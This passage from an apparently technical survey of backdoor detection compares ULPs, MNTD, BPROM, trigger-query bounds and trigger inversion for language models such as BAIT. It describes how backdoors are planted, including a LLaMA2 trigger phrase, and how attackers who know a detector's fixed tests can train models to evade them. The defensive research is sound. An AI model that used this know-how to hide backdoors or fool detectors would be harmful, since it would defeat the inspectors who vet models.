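The total depends mainly on how rare the working triggers are. If one candidate in a million worked, the same formulas would give about 3.7 million candidates and 3.6 billion queries.

This budget is sufficient, but an inspector could use fewer queries by dropping a candidate that fails on its first 20 images instead of testing it on another 495. The analysis also assumes that the inspector knows the target label. A random search can avoid this assumption without extra queries, because each query returns the predicted class and the inspector can count successes for every label at once.

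### Why the other labels matter

When a candidate fails, the model still returns some other class, which may help the inspector choose the next query. Hwang and Seok built two artificial families of backdoored models, FAST and SLOW, to show how much that class can matter.

Suppose the suspect model is one of 24 possible models, each of which responds to a different trigger. The inspector has a list of all 24 triggers and knows which class each possible model would return for each trigger. Sixteen of the models are core models, numbered 0 to 15, and the other eight are auxiliary models. The inspector's task is to name the trigger that works on the suspect model.

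In FAST, a core model responds to an auxiliary model's trigger with class 1 or class 2, depending on one binary digit of its own number. Model 11, for example, is 1011 in binary. Four queries read its digits from right to left and return classes 2, 2, 1 and 2. The inspector then knows that the suspect is model 11 and can name its trigger without having tried it. Auxiliary models return classes 3 and 4 in a similar way, so four queries are always enough.

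SLOW uses the same triggers, but each auxiliary trigger divides the core models less usefully. It makes one of the first eight return class 1 and the other seven return class 2. Among the second eight, one returns class 2 and the other seven return class 1. Eight core models still return each class, as in FAST, but in the worst case each query rules out only one of the first eight, so narrowing them to one takes seven queries.

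If the inspector learns only whether the output was the target label, every failed query rules out a single model in both families. The worst case is then 23 queries. These are the smallest numbers of queries that guarantee success:

| Possible models | FAST | SLOW | Only "target" or "not target" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

Doubling the number of possible models adds one query for FAST but roughly doubles the number for SLOW.

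Every trigger has the same success rate on the corresponding models in both families. If the suspect is equally likely to be any of the models, each query also returns each class with the same probability. Hwang and Seok therefore prove that success rates and class probabilities can't determine, even approximately, how many queries recovery needs. The gap remains if the inspector accepts some fixed chance of failure, and also if each model has two working triggers, so that the inspector doesn't have to identify the model exactly. With 24 models and two triggers each, recovery takes three queries for FAST, four for SLOW and 11 when each query returns only "target" or "not target".

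Hwang and Seok also trained real networks to behave this way. They fine-tuned one CIFAR-10 classifier into 168 versions, covering both families at all three sizes, with black-and-white 4-by-4 patterns as triggers. On a fixed test image, all 6,048 responses matched the design. Each model's own trigger succeeded at least 99.97% of the time, and no other trigger on the list reached 90%. The lowest clean accuracy was 94.52%, against 95.09% for the original classifier, so a test on clean images would hardly distinguish these models from an ordinary one.

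The construction gives the inspector far more knowledge than a real one would have. It also requires someone to train the model to return particular classes for triggers that don't work, which an ordinary attacker has no reason to do. Since every possible model has a backdoor, the results concern recovering a trigger, not deciding whether a backdoor exists. The number of queries that an ordinary backdoored model requires remains unknown.

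### A search on ordinary backdoors

Hwang and Seok also tested whether the other labels help a practical search. They used 24 sets of CIFAR-10 models, each containing a standard patch backdoor and two backdoors designed to resist trigger recovery, GRASP and a variant of BELT called BELT+. Both resistant attacks add training images that carry an altered trigger but keep their correct labels. GRASP adds noise to the trigger's pixels, while BELT+ removes one of its nine pixels. The model learns to ignore triggers that differ slightly from the real one.

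The search tries patterns of white pixels in an 8-by-8 region. It starts with 16 random patterns and then mostly changes one pixel at a time, using earlier results to predict which change will help. Each pattern takes 96 queries. A run succeeds if the best pattern found has a success rate of at least 90% on other images. With all labels visible, these shares of runs succeeded:

| Queries | Patterns tested | Standard patch | GRASP | BELT+ |
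|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 16 | 10.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 8,192 | 85 | 37.5% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 32,768 | 341 | 89.2% | 7.5% | 0% |

For the standard patch, the 16 random starting patterns already included a working one in 13 of 120 runs. This suggests about 0.7% of random patterns work, close to the 1% in the worked example. If that rate were the same for every model, 341 random patterns would include a working one about 91% of the time. The guided search may therefore have done no better than continued guessing.

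Seeing the other labels made no consistent difference either. When the search used only whether the output was the target label, its success rate at the largest budget was 86.7% for the standard patch and 8.3% for GRASP. In principle, the extra labels can't increase the number of queries the best possible search needs, because an inspector can ignore them. This particular search gained little from them, and Hwang and Seok caution that they developed and tested it on the same models.

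## Test inputs trained on reference models

Trigger inversion runs a new optimisation for every suspect model. An inspector can instead optimise inputs once on reference models and reuse them on each suspect model. The gradients come from models the inspector owns, so the inspector only needs to query the suspect model a few times.

### Learning the patterns and the classifier together

Kolouri and colleagues call their test images Universal Litmus Patterns, or ULPs. The inspector starts with N reference networks, each with a label c that is 1 for a backdoored network and 0 for a clean one. The search then adjusts M images z₁ to z_M and a classifier h to minimise

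Σₙ L( h(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M)), cₙ ) + λ · Σₘ R(zₘ)

Here fₙ(z) is the list of raw scores that network n gives to image z, one per class. The method joins the lists for all M images, so ten images and 43 road-sign classes produce 430 numbers. The classifier h, a softmax layer, turns these numbers into a probability that the network has a backdoor. The loss L is small when that probability matches the label.

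R is total variation, a smoothness penalty that adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is zero for a plain grey image and large for random noise.

Each training step runs the images through reference networks, then backpropagates through those networks to update the pixels. The same step also updates the classifier. Kolouri and colleagues also use dropout, which switches off random neurons in the reference networks during training, so that the patterns depend less on one architecture.

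Testing a suspect model then takes one query per pattern and no clean images. The test would probably also work on a service that returns probabilities instead of raw scores, because the logarithms of the probabilities carry almost the same information.

Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each pattern becomes a collage of many possible triggers. A convolutional network responds to a feature almost regardless of its position, so a backdoored network may react to some part of the collage. They offer this intuition without testing it.

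### How much the learning adds

The experiments used 1,000 to 2,000 networks for each dataset and architecture, and all the backdoors were source-specific. Kolouri and colleagues drew 20 small triggers and used ten in the reference models and the other ten in the test models. For traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, the test backdoors also linked pairs of classes that no reference backdoor did.

As a control, they replaced the learned images with random noise and trained only the classifier. The difference between the two shows what learning the images adds. These are the AUROCs, with the best noise result for each dataset:

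| Dataset and architecture | Noise | 1 pattern | 5 patterns | 10 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, VGG | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, VGG | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

On handwritten digits, noise was nearly enough to detect backdoors, perhaps because so much of the training data was poisoned. The default stated ratio was 50%, which meant at least one poisoned image for every two clean ones. When Kolouri and colleagues reduced the ratio to 1%, five learned patterns still scored above 95%, while noise fell to almost 60%. On the other datasets, learned patterns made a large difference even without a lower ratio, although a single pattern often helped little.

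Checking a traffic-sign model took about 20 milliseconds, compared with about 30 minutes for a version of Neural Cleanse that searched every pair of classes. That version was also given the trigger's size and left out the mask penalty, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original method's accuracy.

The test triggers were new but had the same size and style as the reference triggers. When the sizes differed, the AUROC on traffic signs was 0.83 with 7-by-7 reference triggers and 5-by-5 test triggers, and 0.80 with the sizes swapped. The patterns also worked on networks of random depth and width, but somewhat less well when the architecture type changed from VGG to ResNet or from ResNet to VGG.

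### Sampling many kinds of attack

An inspector doesn't know which attack to imitate. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, respond by imitating many. Their method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection or MNTD, draws a new attack at random for each backdoored reference model, using the formula

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · p + α · x)

This is the patch formula with an added transparency α. At α = 0, the pattern p completely covers the pixels under the mask. If the mask covers the whole image and α is 0.9, the pattern is blended into the image at 10% strength. The method also samples the target label and the share of training data that is poisoned, between 5% and 50%. For images, most of the sampled triggers are patches of 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels, and about a fifth cover the whole image. All the sampled backdoors are all-to-one.

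For each task, Xu, Wang and colleagues trained 2,048 backdoored and 2,048 clean reference models. They then optimised ten queries together with a meta-classifier, a classifier whose training examples are models. Their objective is much like that of Kolouri and colleagues, but it has no smoothness penalty and the classifier is a small two-layer network.

Query tuning optimises the inputs, which start as random noise. The method was adapted from earlier work on inferring a hidden model's architecture. Leaving the inputs untuned reduced the AUROC by up to 30%.

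### Learning from clean models alone

Xu, Wang and colleagues also tried a variant that needs no backdoored examples. It learns what clean models look like and flags anything different. If s(f) is the meta-classifier's score for a model and θ its parameters, the variant minimises

½ · size(θ) + (1/ν) · average of max(0, ρ − s(f)) − ρ

over the clean reference models. The last term pushes the threshold ρ up, while the middle term penalises clean models that fall below it. If ρ rises slightly, the middle term grows by 1/ν times the share of models below the threshold, and the last term falls by 1. The two balance when that share equals ν, so ν sets roughly how many clean reference models the variant treats as outliers.

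The tests covered images, spoken commands, electricity readings and film reviews. For sound and electricity, a "patch" replaces a short stretch of the recording. In reviews it is a phrase of one or two words. Each test had 256 backdoored and 256 clean models:

| Task and trigger | Neural Cleanse | MNTD, clean references only | MNTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 0.92 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Digits, blend | 0.90 | 0.50 or less | 1.00 |
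| CIFAR-10, patch | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, blend | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Speech, patch | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Speech, blend | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Electricity, patch | not applicable | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Electricity, blend | not applicable | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, phrase | not applicable | 0.50 or less | 0.89 |

The full method averaged 0.97. The clean-only variant was sometimes excellent and sometimes no better than guessing, and Xu, Wang and colleagues could not explain why. An inspector with one suspect model cannot tell which case applies. Neural Cleanse has no result for the last three rows because those tasks have only two classes, too few for its outlier test.

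The film-review result required more than score access. Gradient descent can't adjust words in small steps, so the method tunes the numerical vectors that represent words inside the model. The inspector must then feed these vectors into the suspect model, bypassing its text input.

### What the reference models cost

Both methods need less access to the suspect model but require more from the inspector beforehand. The inspector must know the task, because the reference models need the same list of classes as the suspect model. A classifier trained on scores for ten classes can't accept the output of a 43-class model. The inspector also needs data for the task and the computing power to train hundreds or thousands of networks.

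For handwritten digits, each reference model took about 12 seconds to train on one graphics card, and the meta-classifier took 125 seconds. Training all of them took about 14 hours in total. Checking a suspect model then took 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse, so MNTD saves time overall only after it has checked about 860 suspect models for the same task.

A digit classifier is a tiny network, but if each reference model took an hour to train, training 4,096 of them would occupy one GPU for 171 days. Xu, Wang and colleagues still got good results on digits and CIFAR-10 with 256 reference models. The method makes most sense for someone who vets many models for one task, such as the operator of a model marketplace.

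Another criticism, made in *MM-BD* (2022), is that training reference models takes a relatively large number of clean samples and heavy computation. MM-BD's own detector doesn't use reference models. MNTD trained its reference models on 2% of the original training data, or 1,000 images for CIFAR-10, which is only enough to train poor models. The clean CIFAR-10 reference models averaged 39% accuracy, compared with 61% for the clean suspect models, yet the patch and blend backdoors were still detectable. Reference models therefore don't have to be good enough to use, so someone able to train them could still need to buy a model.

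Competitions supply reference models, so inspectors don't have to train their own. Most rounds of the programme that Reese and colleagues describe included labelled clean and backdoored models. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) used those models, along with others from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, to train simple classifiers on model weights. These classifiers require access to the suspect model's weights. Outside a competition, an inspector may not find reference models for the task at hand.

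### When the real attack is different

Everything depends on the reference models resembling the suspect model closely enough. Xu, Wang and colleagues tested this by changing one thing at a time:

| What differed from the reference models | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trigger shapes that change many more pixels, digits | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| The same shapes, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| All-to-all backdoors | 0.99 to 1.00 |
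| Backdoors planted without poisoning the training set | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| Reference models trained on a different digit dataset | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Reference models trained on photographs from Tiny ImageNet, tested on CIFAR-10 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| An architecture missing from the reference models | 0.81 to 0.90 |

The method worked well on new triggers but less well on new data or architectures. The architecture test also used a harder task, telling dogs from cats in ImageNet photographs, and had only 64 reference models for each known architecture. More reference models might have helped.

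An independent test was much less favourable. Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020), in *Odyssey*, built a collection of 3,460 clean and backdoored models called Odysseus. Its CIFAR-10 part mixes four architectures, dozens of trigger patterns in random positions and several ways of assigning target labels. They compared detectors on this part, on models from the first TrojAI competition rounds, and on Kolouri and colleagues' own Tiny ImageNet models. These are accuracies, so 50% is about what guessing would achieve on a balanced set:

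| Test models | ULPs | MNTD | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odysseus, CIFAR-10 | 68.6% | 92.5% | 66.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet models from the ULP study | 96.5% | 53.4% | 67.6% |
| TrojAI, round 0 | 62.5% | 65.1% | 65.0% |
| TrojAI, round 1 | 56.9% | 57.5% | 57.7% |
| TrojAI, round 2 | 54.0% | 49.0% | 57.1% |
| CIFAR-10, unseen colour-filter triggers | 62.9% | 61.4% | not tested |

MNTD reached 92.5% accuracy in a favourable setting, where Edraki and colleagues trained the detector on 80% of the Odysseus models and tested it on the rest. In what they call its original black-box mode, accuracy fell to 64.16%. They don't describe that mode in detail, but in the original method the inspector trains the reference models without seeing the attacker's models. The 28-point drop therefore probably comes from having to guess what the attacks look like.

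The filter result supports the same conclusion, since neither method's training included filters. The TrojAI results are harder to interpret. Neural Cleanse uses no reference models and did about as badly, so the TrojAI models may just be difficult. Edraki and colleagues were also promoting their own detector, which scored 98.7% on Odysseus and 73% to 85% on the three TrojAI rounds.

Reference models from the same source don't guarantee success either. *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (2021) trained ULPs on batches of 500 models from TrojAI's round 1 and tested them on other models from that round, with AUROCs of 0.62 for one architecture and 0.63 for another. Each backdoored model in the round responds to a randomly generated polygon, whereas Kolouri and colleagues' reference models shared ten triggers. A few images may not be able to capture that much variety, though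 a longer search might have found better images.

### Backdoors without a fixed pattern

The assumption is harder to maintain when the trigger is a kind of object rather than a patch or filter. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained to put a whole category of unrelated pictures into one class, so that they classify fruit, for example, as "horse".

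Berta and colleagues consider a scenario in which a consumer-protection authority secretly orders a model from a training service. The authority chooses the data and the training recipe, so it can train close copies of the model. They trained ULPs on 180 reference models and tested them on 25 clean and 25 backdoored models. ULPs scored 0.28 on Youden's J, which is the true-positive rate plus the true-negative rate minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. A score of 0.28 is equivalent to 32 correct verdicts out of 50.

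Their own method reached a J of 0.72, or 43 correct. It measures how far the suspect model's outputs differ from those of clean reference models on the same inputs, and uses the reference pool to choose the threshold. With random pools of only 28 reference models, it averaged 0.68. The best inputs were images optimised on the suspect model to activate a class while looking unlike that class's normal members. Optimising them requires access to the model's gradients and internal features. With ordinary test images, which require only the model's output scores, J was 0.48.

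Kolouri and colleagues used different triggers in their reference and test models, so Berta and colleagues are not quite right when they explain the poor ULP result by saying that the method assumes identical triggers. The comparison is still hard for ULPs, though, because Kolouri and colleagues used only small patches as triggers and had several times as many reference models.

Berta and colleagues estimate that, even with a small pool of reference models, their method takes about a hundred times as much computation as training a single model. This is partly because they recommend adversarial training, which makes models resistant to small input changes but takes longer. The authority can reuse the result as long as the test task stays secret.

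### An attacker who knows the test

If the test inputs are fixed, an attacker who knows them can train a model to evade detection. Kolouri and colleagues gave an attacker access to the patterns and the detector's classifier, and the attacker added a penalty to the training loss whenever the detector flagged the model as backdoored. The detector then classified the resulting models as clean. Their outputs still formed a separate group from those of clean models, so a classifier trained on such examples might detect them.

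MNTD failed against the same kind of attack, which barely reduced the backdoored models' accuracy or attack success rate. Xu, Wang and colleagues responded by fixing the meta-classifier's parameters at random values and tuning only the queries. An attacker who knows the procedure but not the random values has to guess them when training a model to evade detection. The inspector can also draw new values later without retraining the reference models, the step that takes the most computation.

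This version averaged an AUROC of 0.89 against the informed attacker, ranging from 0.76 for blend attacks on CIFAR-10 to 0.97 for patch attacks on electricity data. Against ordinary attacks, it did worse than standard MNTD on CIFAR-10 blend attacks (0.84 versus 0.95) but better on film reviews (0.97 versus 0.89).

### Learned probes after 2020

Researchers in weight-space learning now use the same technique to predict many properties of trained networks, and they call the learned inputs probes. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024) starts from a baseline almost identical to MNTD, with directly optimised probes and a small classifier, and then uses a generator network to produce the probes instead.

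Later methods use more of the model's internals. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024) sends probes through a single layer instead of the whole network, which requires access to the weights. *The Reference Matters* (2026) builds on that approach. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) combines responses from several layers and usually beats probes that use only the final output.

That work is also relevant to the problem of unfamiliar architectures. When the networks varied in architecture, probe-based methods predicted their accuracy much better than methods that analysed the weights. The tests involved predicting a network's accuracy or identifying the picture it encoded, so they don't show that newer probes would find backdoors better.

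*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) detects backdoors without learning its test inputs. It sends random numbers to a model's head, the final part that turns features into a prediction, and flags the model if its average confidence in any class is too high. Random inputs performed poorly as a control in Kolouri and colleagues' experiments, but those were random pixels fed in at the front of the network. Head probing also requires access to the model's interior. BPROM, the prompting method of Huang and colleagues, needs only score access and uses far fewer reference models than ULPs or MNTD.

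## Visual prompts as a test for backdoors

Huang and colleagues proposed BPROM in 2024. It tests a model for backdoors by measuring how well a frame of adjustable pixels, called a visual prompt, adapts the model to an unrelated task. It does not search for a trigger. Researchers first studied such frames as a way to misuse other people's models.

### A new task for a frozen model

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made six ImageNet classifiers classify handwritten digits without changing any weights. They put each 28-by-28 digit in the middle of a much larger picture and arbitrarily assigned an ImageNet label to each of the ten digits. In a similar task, where the classifiers counted white squares, "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

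They write the framed picture roughly as

v = u + tanh(W · M)

where u is the small image on a blank canvas, W holds the adjustable numbers, and M is 0 over the image and 1 in the frame around it. Gradient descent looks for the W that minimises

average of [−log P(h(y) | v)] + λ · (sum of the squares of W)

Here y is the correct answer on the new task and h(y) is the ImageNet label that stands for it. The first term is the cross-entropy, as in Neural Cleanse. But a trigger should make the model give every image the same label, while a prompt must let the label depend on the image inside the frame.

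In a linear model, the frame would add a fixed amount to each class's score, whatever image it surrounded. It could bias the model toward one class but not change how the model processes the image. Prompts work only because a deep network combines the frame and the image nonlinearly.

With one learned frame per model, the six classifiers labeled 95% to 98% of unseen digits correctly. On CIFAR-10 photographs, their accuracy was 59% to 69%. *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models* (Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues, 2022) later used the same technique to adapt models for legitimate purposes and called it visual prompting. *BlackVIP* (2023) points out that reprogramming and visual prompting have different motives but share a general idea.

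### Why a backdoor might spoil the prompt

A classifier divides its feature space into regions, one for each class. A good prompt moves the images of each new class into the region of the label assigned to it. In a backdoored model, the trigger moves an image from any class to the target label in one small step. Huang and colleagues, following Wang and colleagues, conclude that the target's region borders all the others. Clean datasets don't have a class like that, so Huang and colleagues expect the new classes to fit the distorted regions badly. They call this mismatch class subspace inconsistency.

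In support, they cite a theorem that the error on the new task is at most the error on the original task plus a term for poor alignment. A backdoor might raise that limit, but the actual error can stay well below it. The geometric argument also has a gap, because the short step to the target exists only in the direction of the trigger, and the optimiser can choose a frame that contains nothing like the trigger.

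The more direct evidence comes from backdoored models with one, two or three target classes. These are the accuracies of the prompted models on the new task:

| Target classes | CIFAR-10 model | Traffic-sign model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.9% | 27.1% |
| 2 | 24.3% | 19.9% |
| 3 | 23.4% | 19.9% |

Accuracy falls as the theory predicts, although a third target class makes little difference. The paper's tables show the effect of adding a second backdoor target, but none gives the prompted accuracy of a clean model, so they don't show the effect of the first.

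Clean figures from other experiments can't replace the missing ones. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) prompted a clean ImageNet model and measured accuracies of 51.6% on CIFAR-10, 57.9% on photographed house numbers and 75.7% on satellite images. Their model and tasks differ from those of Huang and colleagues, but the results show that the choice of task alone can change a clean model's accuracy by 24 percentage points.

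### From prompt to verdict

Because a normal accuracy is hard to define, BPROM learns from reference models what to expect:

1. The inspector takes a small clean sample from the suspect model's own task and trains about ten clean reference models on it. Adding a trigger to some of the images and changing their labels gives the data for about ten backdoored ones.
2. For each reference model, the inspector learns a prompt by gradient descent on an outside dataset. In most of the tests this was STL-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles.
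3. The inspector sends framed test images from the outside dataset through each reference model and joins the resulting class probabilities into one long list. A random forest, which combines the votes of 10,000 decision trees, learns to tell the clean models' lists from the backdoored models' lists.
4. The inspector learns a prompt for the suspect model without gradients, for instance with CMA-ES. This algorithm draws a batch of random frames around its current guess and ranks them by their loss. It then moves the guess towards the better frames and adjusts the spread of the next batch to favour directions that worked.
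5. The suspect model classifies the same test images inside its own frame, and the forest gives the verdict.

The forest receives probabilities, not an accuracy figure. It can use any difference between the two groups of probabilities, so good detection results would not confirm the explanation about neighbouring classes. BPROM resembles MNTD in this respect, but it first adapts the input to each model. Kolouri and colleagues tested how much their learned images helped by replacing them with random noise. Huang and colleagues report no such test, so it isn't clear how much the learned frame contributes.

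### Results on unfamiliar attacks

Huang and colleagues trained the forest only on reference models with simple patch backdoors, then tested BPROM on nine attacks, including warps and sample-specific triggers. The main comparison covers eight of these attacks, with 30 clean and 30 backdoored models. BPROM's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 1.000 for all eight. On traffic signs, it was 0.933 for warping and quantisation triggers and 1.000 for the rest.

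Detection still worked well when the suspect models had a different architecture from the reference models. With ResNet18 reference models and MobileNetV2 suspect models, the AUROC stayed at 1.000 for the three attacks tested. Among the new architectures, Swin Transformers had the lowest AUROC, at 0.800 for two of the attacks.

For MNTD on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues quote AUROCs of 0.92 for patches and 0.955 for blended triggers, compared with 1.0 for BPROM. The MNTD figures closely match those in the original MNTD paper, which used different models, so the two methods were probably not tested on the same networks. Most of the other defences in the comparison look for triggered images instead of backdoored models. MM-BD, which judges whole models, averaged 0.838 on CIFAR-10 and 0.667 on traffic signs.

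The number of reference models matters up to about 20:

| Reference models | CIFAR-10, blend | CIFAR-10, adaptive blend | Traffic signs, blend | Traffic signs, adaptive blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.938 | 0.789 | 0.967 |
| 10 | 0.874 | 0.985 | 0.854 | 0.989 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The adaptive blend attack is designed to give triggered and clean images similar internal representations in the network. Oddly, BPROM detects it more easily than the ordinary blend when there are few reference models.

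Huang and colleagues also report F1 scores of 0.81 for CIFAR-10 and 0.75 for traffic signs, using a single reference model and no clean samples from the suspect model's task. If half the suspect models have backdoors, flagging every model gives an F1 score of 0.67, so these results are only modestly better.

BPROM struggles with all-to-all backdoors. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's greater control over how such a backdoor distorts the features. A simpler reason also follows from their theory. If the trigger makes the model classify a 3 as a 4 and a 4 as a 5, each class gains borders only with the classes before and after it, so no class borders all the others. The same reasoning suggests that source-specific backdoors would be hard to detect, but the tests cover only backdoors that send every class to the target.

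### A signal that doesn't follow the trigger

If the explanation is right, prompted accuracy should depend on whether the trigger works. Huang and colleagues varied the share of poisoned training data and the size of a blended trigger in CIFAR-10 models:

| Setting | Trigger's success rate | Prompted accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% poisoned | 99.6% | 53.0% | 0.607 |
| 10% poisoned | 99.0% | 47.7% | 0.933 |
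| 20% poisoned | 99.8% | 39.9% | 1.000 |
| 4-by-4 trigger | 26.9% | 38.3% | 1.000 |
| 8-by-8 trigger | 97.4% | 35.2% | 1.000 |
| 16-by-16 trigger | 99.4% | 31.7% | 1.000 |

In the first three rows, the trigger works almost every time, so the target label is about equally easy to reach in all three. As the poisoned share grows, prompted accuracy falls by 13 points and detection goes from poor to perfect. Huang and colleagues attribute this to poisoning distorting the features more as its share increases. If so, BPROM can miss a fully working backdoor that did little other damage.

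With the smallest adaptive blend, the trigger worked only 1.6% of the time, but BPROM still had an AUROC of 1.000. Flagging a model that someone tried and failed to backdoor is useful to a cautious buyer. However, a trigger that rarely works can't have brought the target class next to every other class, so the forest must be using some other trace of the poisoned training.

The results also conflict. For blended triggers on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 1.000 in the main tests, where only 0.3% of the training data was poisoned, but 0.607 when 5% was poisoned. Patch backdoors were detectable at 0.2%. The paper calls the variation "minor fluctuations" and doesn't explain the difference.

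### When a clean model takes a prompt badly

Reprogramming can fail for reasons unrelated to an attacker. When Elsayed and colleagues tried to reprogram networks with random weights to classify digits, five of the six architectures reached only 10% to 45% accuracy, while the sixth reached 93%. According to *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), success depends on a model's average gradient with respect to its input, which is larger when the gradients for different images point the same way. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) says that when and why the technique works is "still largely a mystery".

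Accuracy also depends on how well the two tasks match. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so the two tasks are closely related. STL-10 has nothing in common with traffic signs, and the prompted traffic-sign models did much worse, with accuracies between 11% and 27%. *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting* (2023) shows that the pairing of labels affects accuracy too, and BPROM leaves out the optional step that would learn a better pairing.

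Another possible cause is the search for the prompt. In *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) prompted the same CLIP model for ten tasks. Prompts learned with exact gradients averaged 74.4% accuracy, while two methods that estimate gradients from outputs averaged 61.4% and 62.9%. BPROM uses exact gradients for the reference models but CMA-ES for the suspect, so a clean suspect could look worse than the clean reference models because its prompt is worse. The study did not test CMA-ES, so the size of this effect in BPROM is unknown.

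The tests by Huang and colleagues rule out some of these causes. Clean suspect models had 93.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, their original task, and backdoored ones had 92.6% to 94.1%, so BPROM wasn't just picking out poor classifiers. The clean reference models were trained on at most 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and must have been much less accurate than the suspects, which should make the forest less likely to classify a model as backdoored because its accuracy is low.

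But the tests don't include clean models that are unusual in other ways, such as models trained on data with accidental labelling mistakes or models compressed after training. Labelling mistakes would be an especially good control, because they also damage the features but don't create a trigger.

One result suggests that BPROM can raise many false alarms. When the outside dataset was house numbers instead of STL-10, BPROM's AUROC on traffic-sign models with warping triggers fell to 0.500, with an F1 score of 0.667. A detector that flags every model would get the same scores on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. For patch triggers the scores were 0.867 and 0.882, which would be consistent with 30 correct detections and eight false alarms among 30 clean models. Huang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the choice of outside dataset has no significant effect. It made little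 difference on CIFAR-10 models, where the average AUROC was 0.995.

### Data, queries and computing time

BPROM needs class probabilities from the suspect model, a labeled outside dataset, reference models and a sample from the suspect model's task. The sample can be small. When Huang and colleagues reduced it from 1,000 images to 100 on CIFAR-10, AUROC stayed at 1.000, which is surprising because each reference model then had only about ten images per class to learn from. Training with 20 ResNet18 reference models took 4.8 hours on a workstation with one graphics card, and the inspector can reuse the forest for other suspect models on the same task.

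BPROM has to learn a new prompt for each suspect model, and Huang and colleagues don't say how many queries this takes. To use invented figures, if CMA-ES tried 20 frames per round on 100 images each for 1,000 rounds, it would make two million queries, which would cost $2,000 at the earlier rate of a dollar per thousand. Unlike B3D and DeBackdoor, BPROM runs one search per model regardless of the number of labels.

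Results on larger models are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues report that existing gradient-free methods needed about 100 million queries to adapt CLIP to a single flower dataset. One such method improved the accuracy of GPT-4o, OpenAI's commercial model, by only 0.7%, which they attribute to the model's low sensitivity to small changes in its input. BPROM would have little to measure if the frame had almost no effect on a clean model's output.

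No other group appears to have replicated BPROM or published a direct successor by late 2026, so its near-perfect scores come from one laboratory's models. Huang and colleagues said it was unknown how an attacker could train a model to avoid the mismatch between classes. Yang and colleagues have since built backdoored models that visual prompts could usually adapt to a new task at least as well as clean models, but they knew roughly what that task would be and didn't test BPROM. An inspector could make it harder to prepare a model this way by keeping the outside dataset secret.

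## Trigger search in language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. As with the film reviews in the MNTD tests, gradient descent can't change tokens in small steps, because there are no intermediate values between two tokens such as "tell" and "seriously". It can adjust the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, but the resulting vector usually matches no token.

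Trying every phrase works only for the shortest triggers, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 900 million two-token strings and 27 trillion three-token strings.

A text classifier has a short list of labels, so the inspector can run one search per label, as in Neural Cleanse. T-Miner (2021), an early method for text classifiers, trained a generator network to rewrite texts until the suspect model changed its label, then looked for a trigger in the generator's output. With a generative model, the target can be any text, so there is no short list to search. Meta's LLaMA2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3.4 × 10³¹ possible targets of seven tokens.

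### Searching for trigger and target together

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tries to get around the missing list by searching for the trigger and the target text at once. The search adjusts a candidate trigger until the model predicts the same first output token for every clean prompt in a set when the trigger is added. The most likely token becomes the start of the presumed target. The search then repeats this for each subsequent output token, while trying to preserve the trigger's effect on the earlier ones.

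Each added token creates another objective that the trigger must satisfy. Four optimisers, run for 1,000 steps each, failed to converge on a LLaMA2-7B model with the planted trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". The loss fluctuated and ended at about 4.5, whereas the true trigger and target would have given 0.1. Over a larger set of models, five optimisers adapted in this way had an average AUROC of only 0.61.

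### Growing a trigger token by token

If the model has only a few possible answers, a greedy search can do without gradients. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, try every single token as a trigger, keep the best 20, extend each of them with every other token in every order, and again keep the best 20. They stop at three tokens. For a candidate trigger z and target class t, the score to minimise is

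L(z) = M(z) + λ · K(z)

M(z) measures whether the candidate works. It is the true class's probability minus the target's, averaged over clean texts from other classes. It is 1 if the model always assigns probability 1 to the true class and −1 if it always assigns probability 1 to the target.

Adding "magnificent" to a negative review pushes a film-review classifier towards "positive" even if nobody has tampered with the model. A pixel search has a milder form of this problem. The penalty K(z) addresses it by measuring the cosine similarity between the network's activations for the candidate and its activations for clean texts of the target class. Words that merely resemble positive reviews therefore get a worse score.

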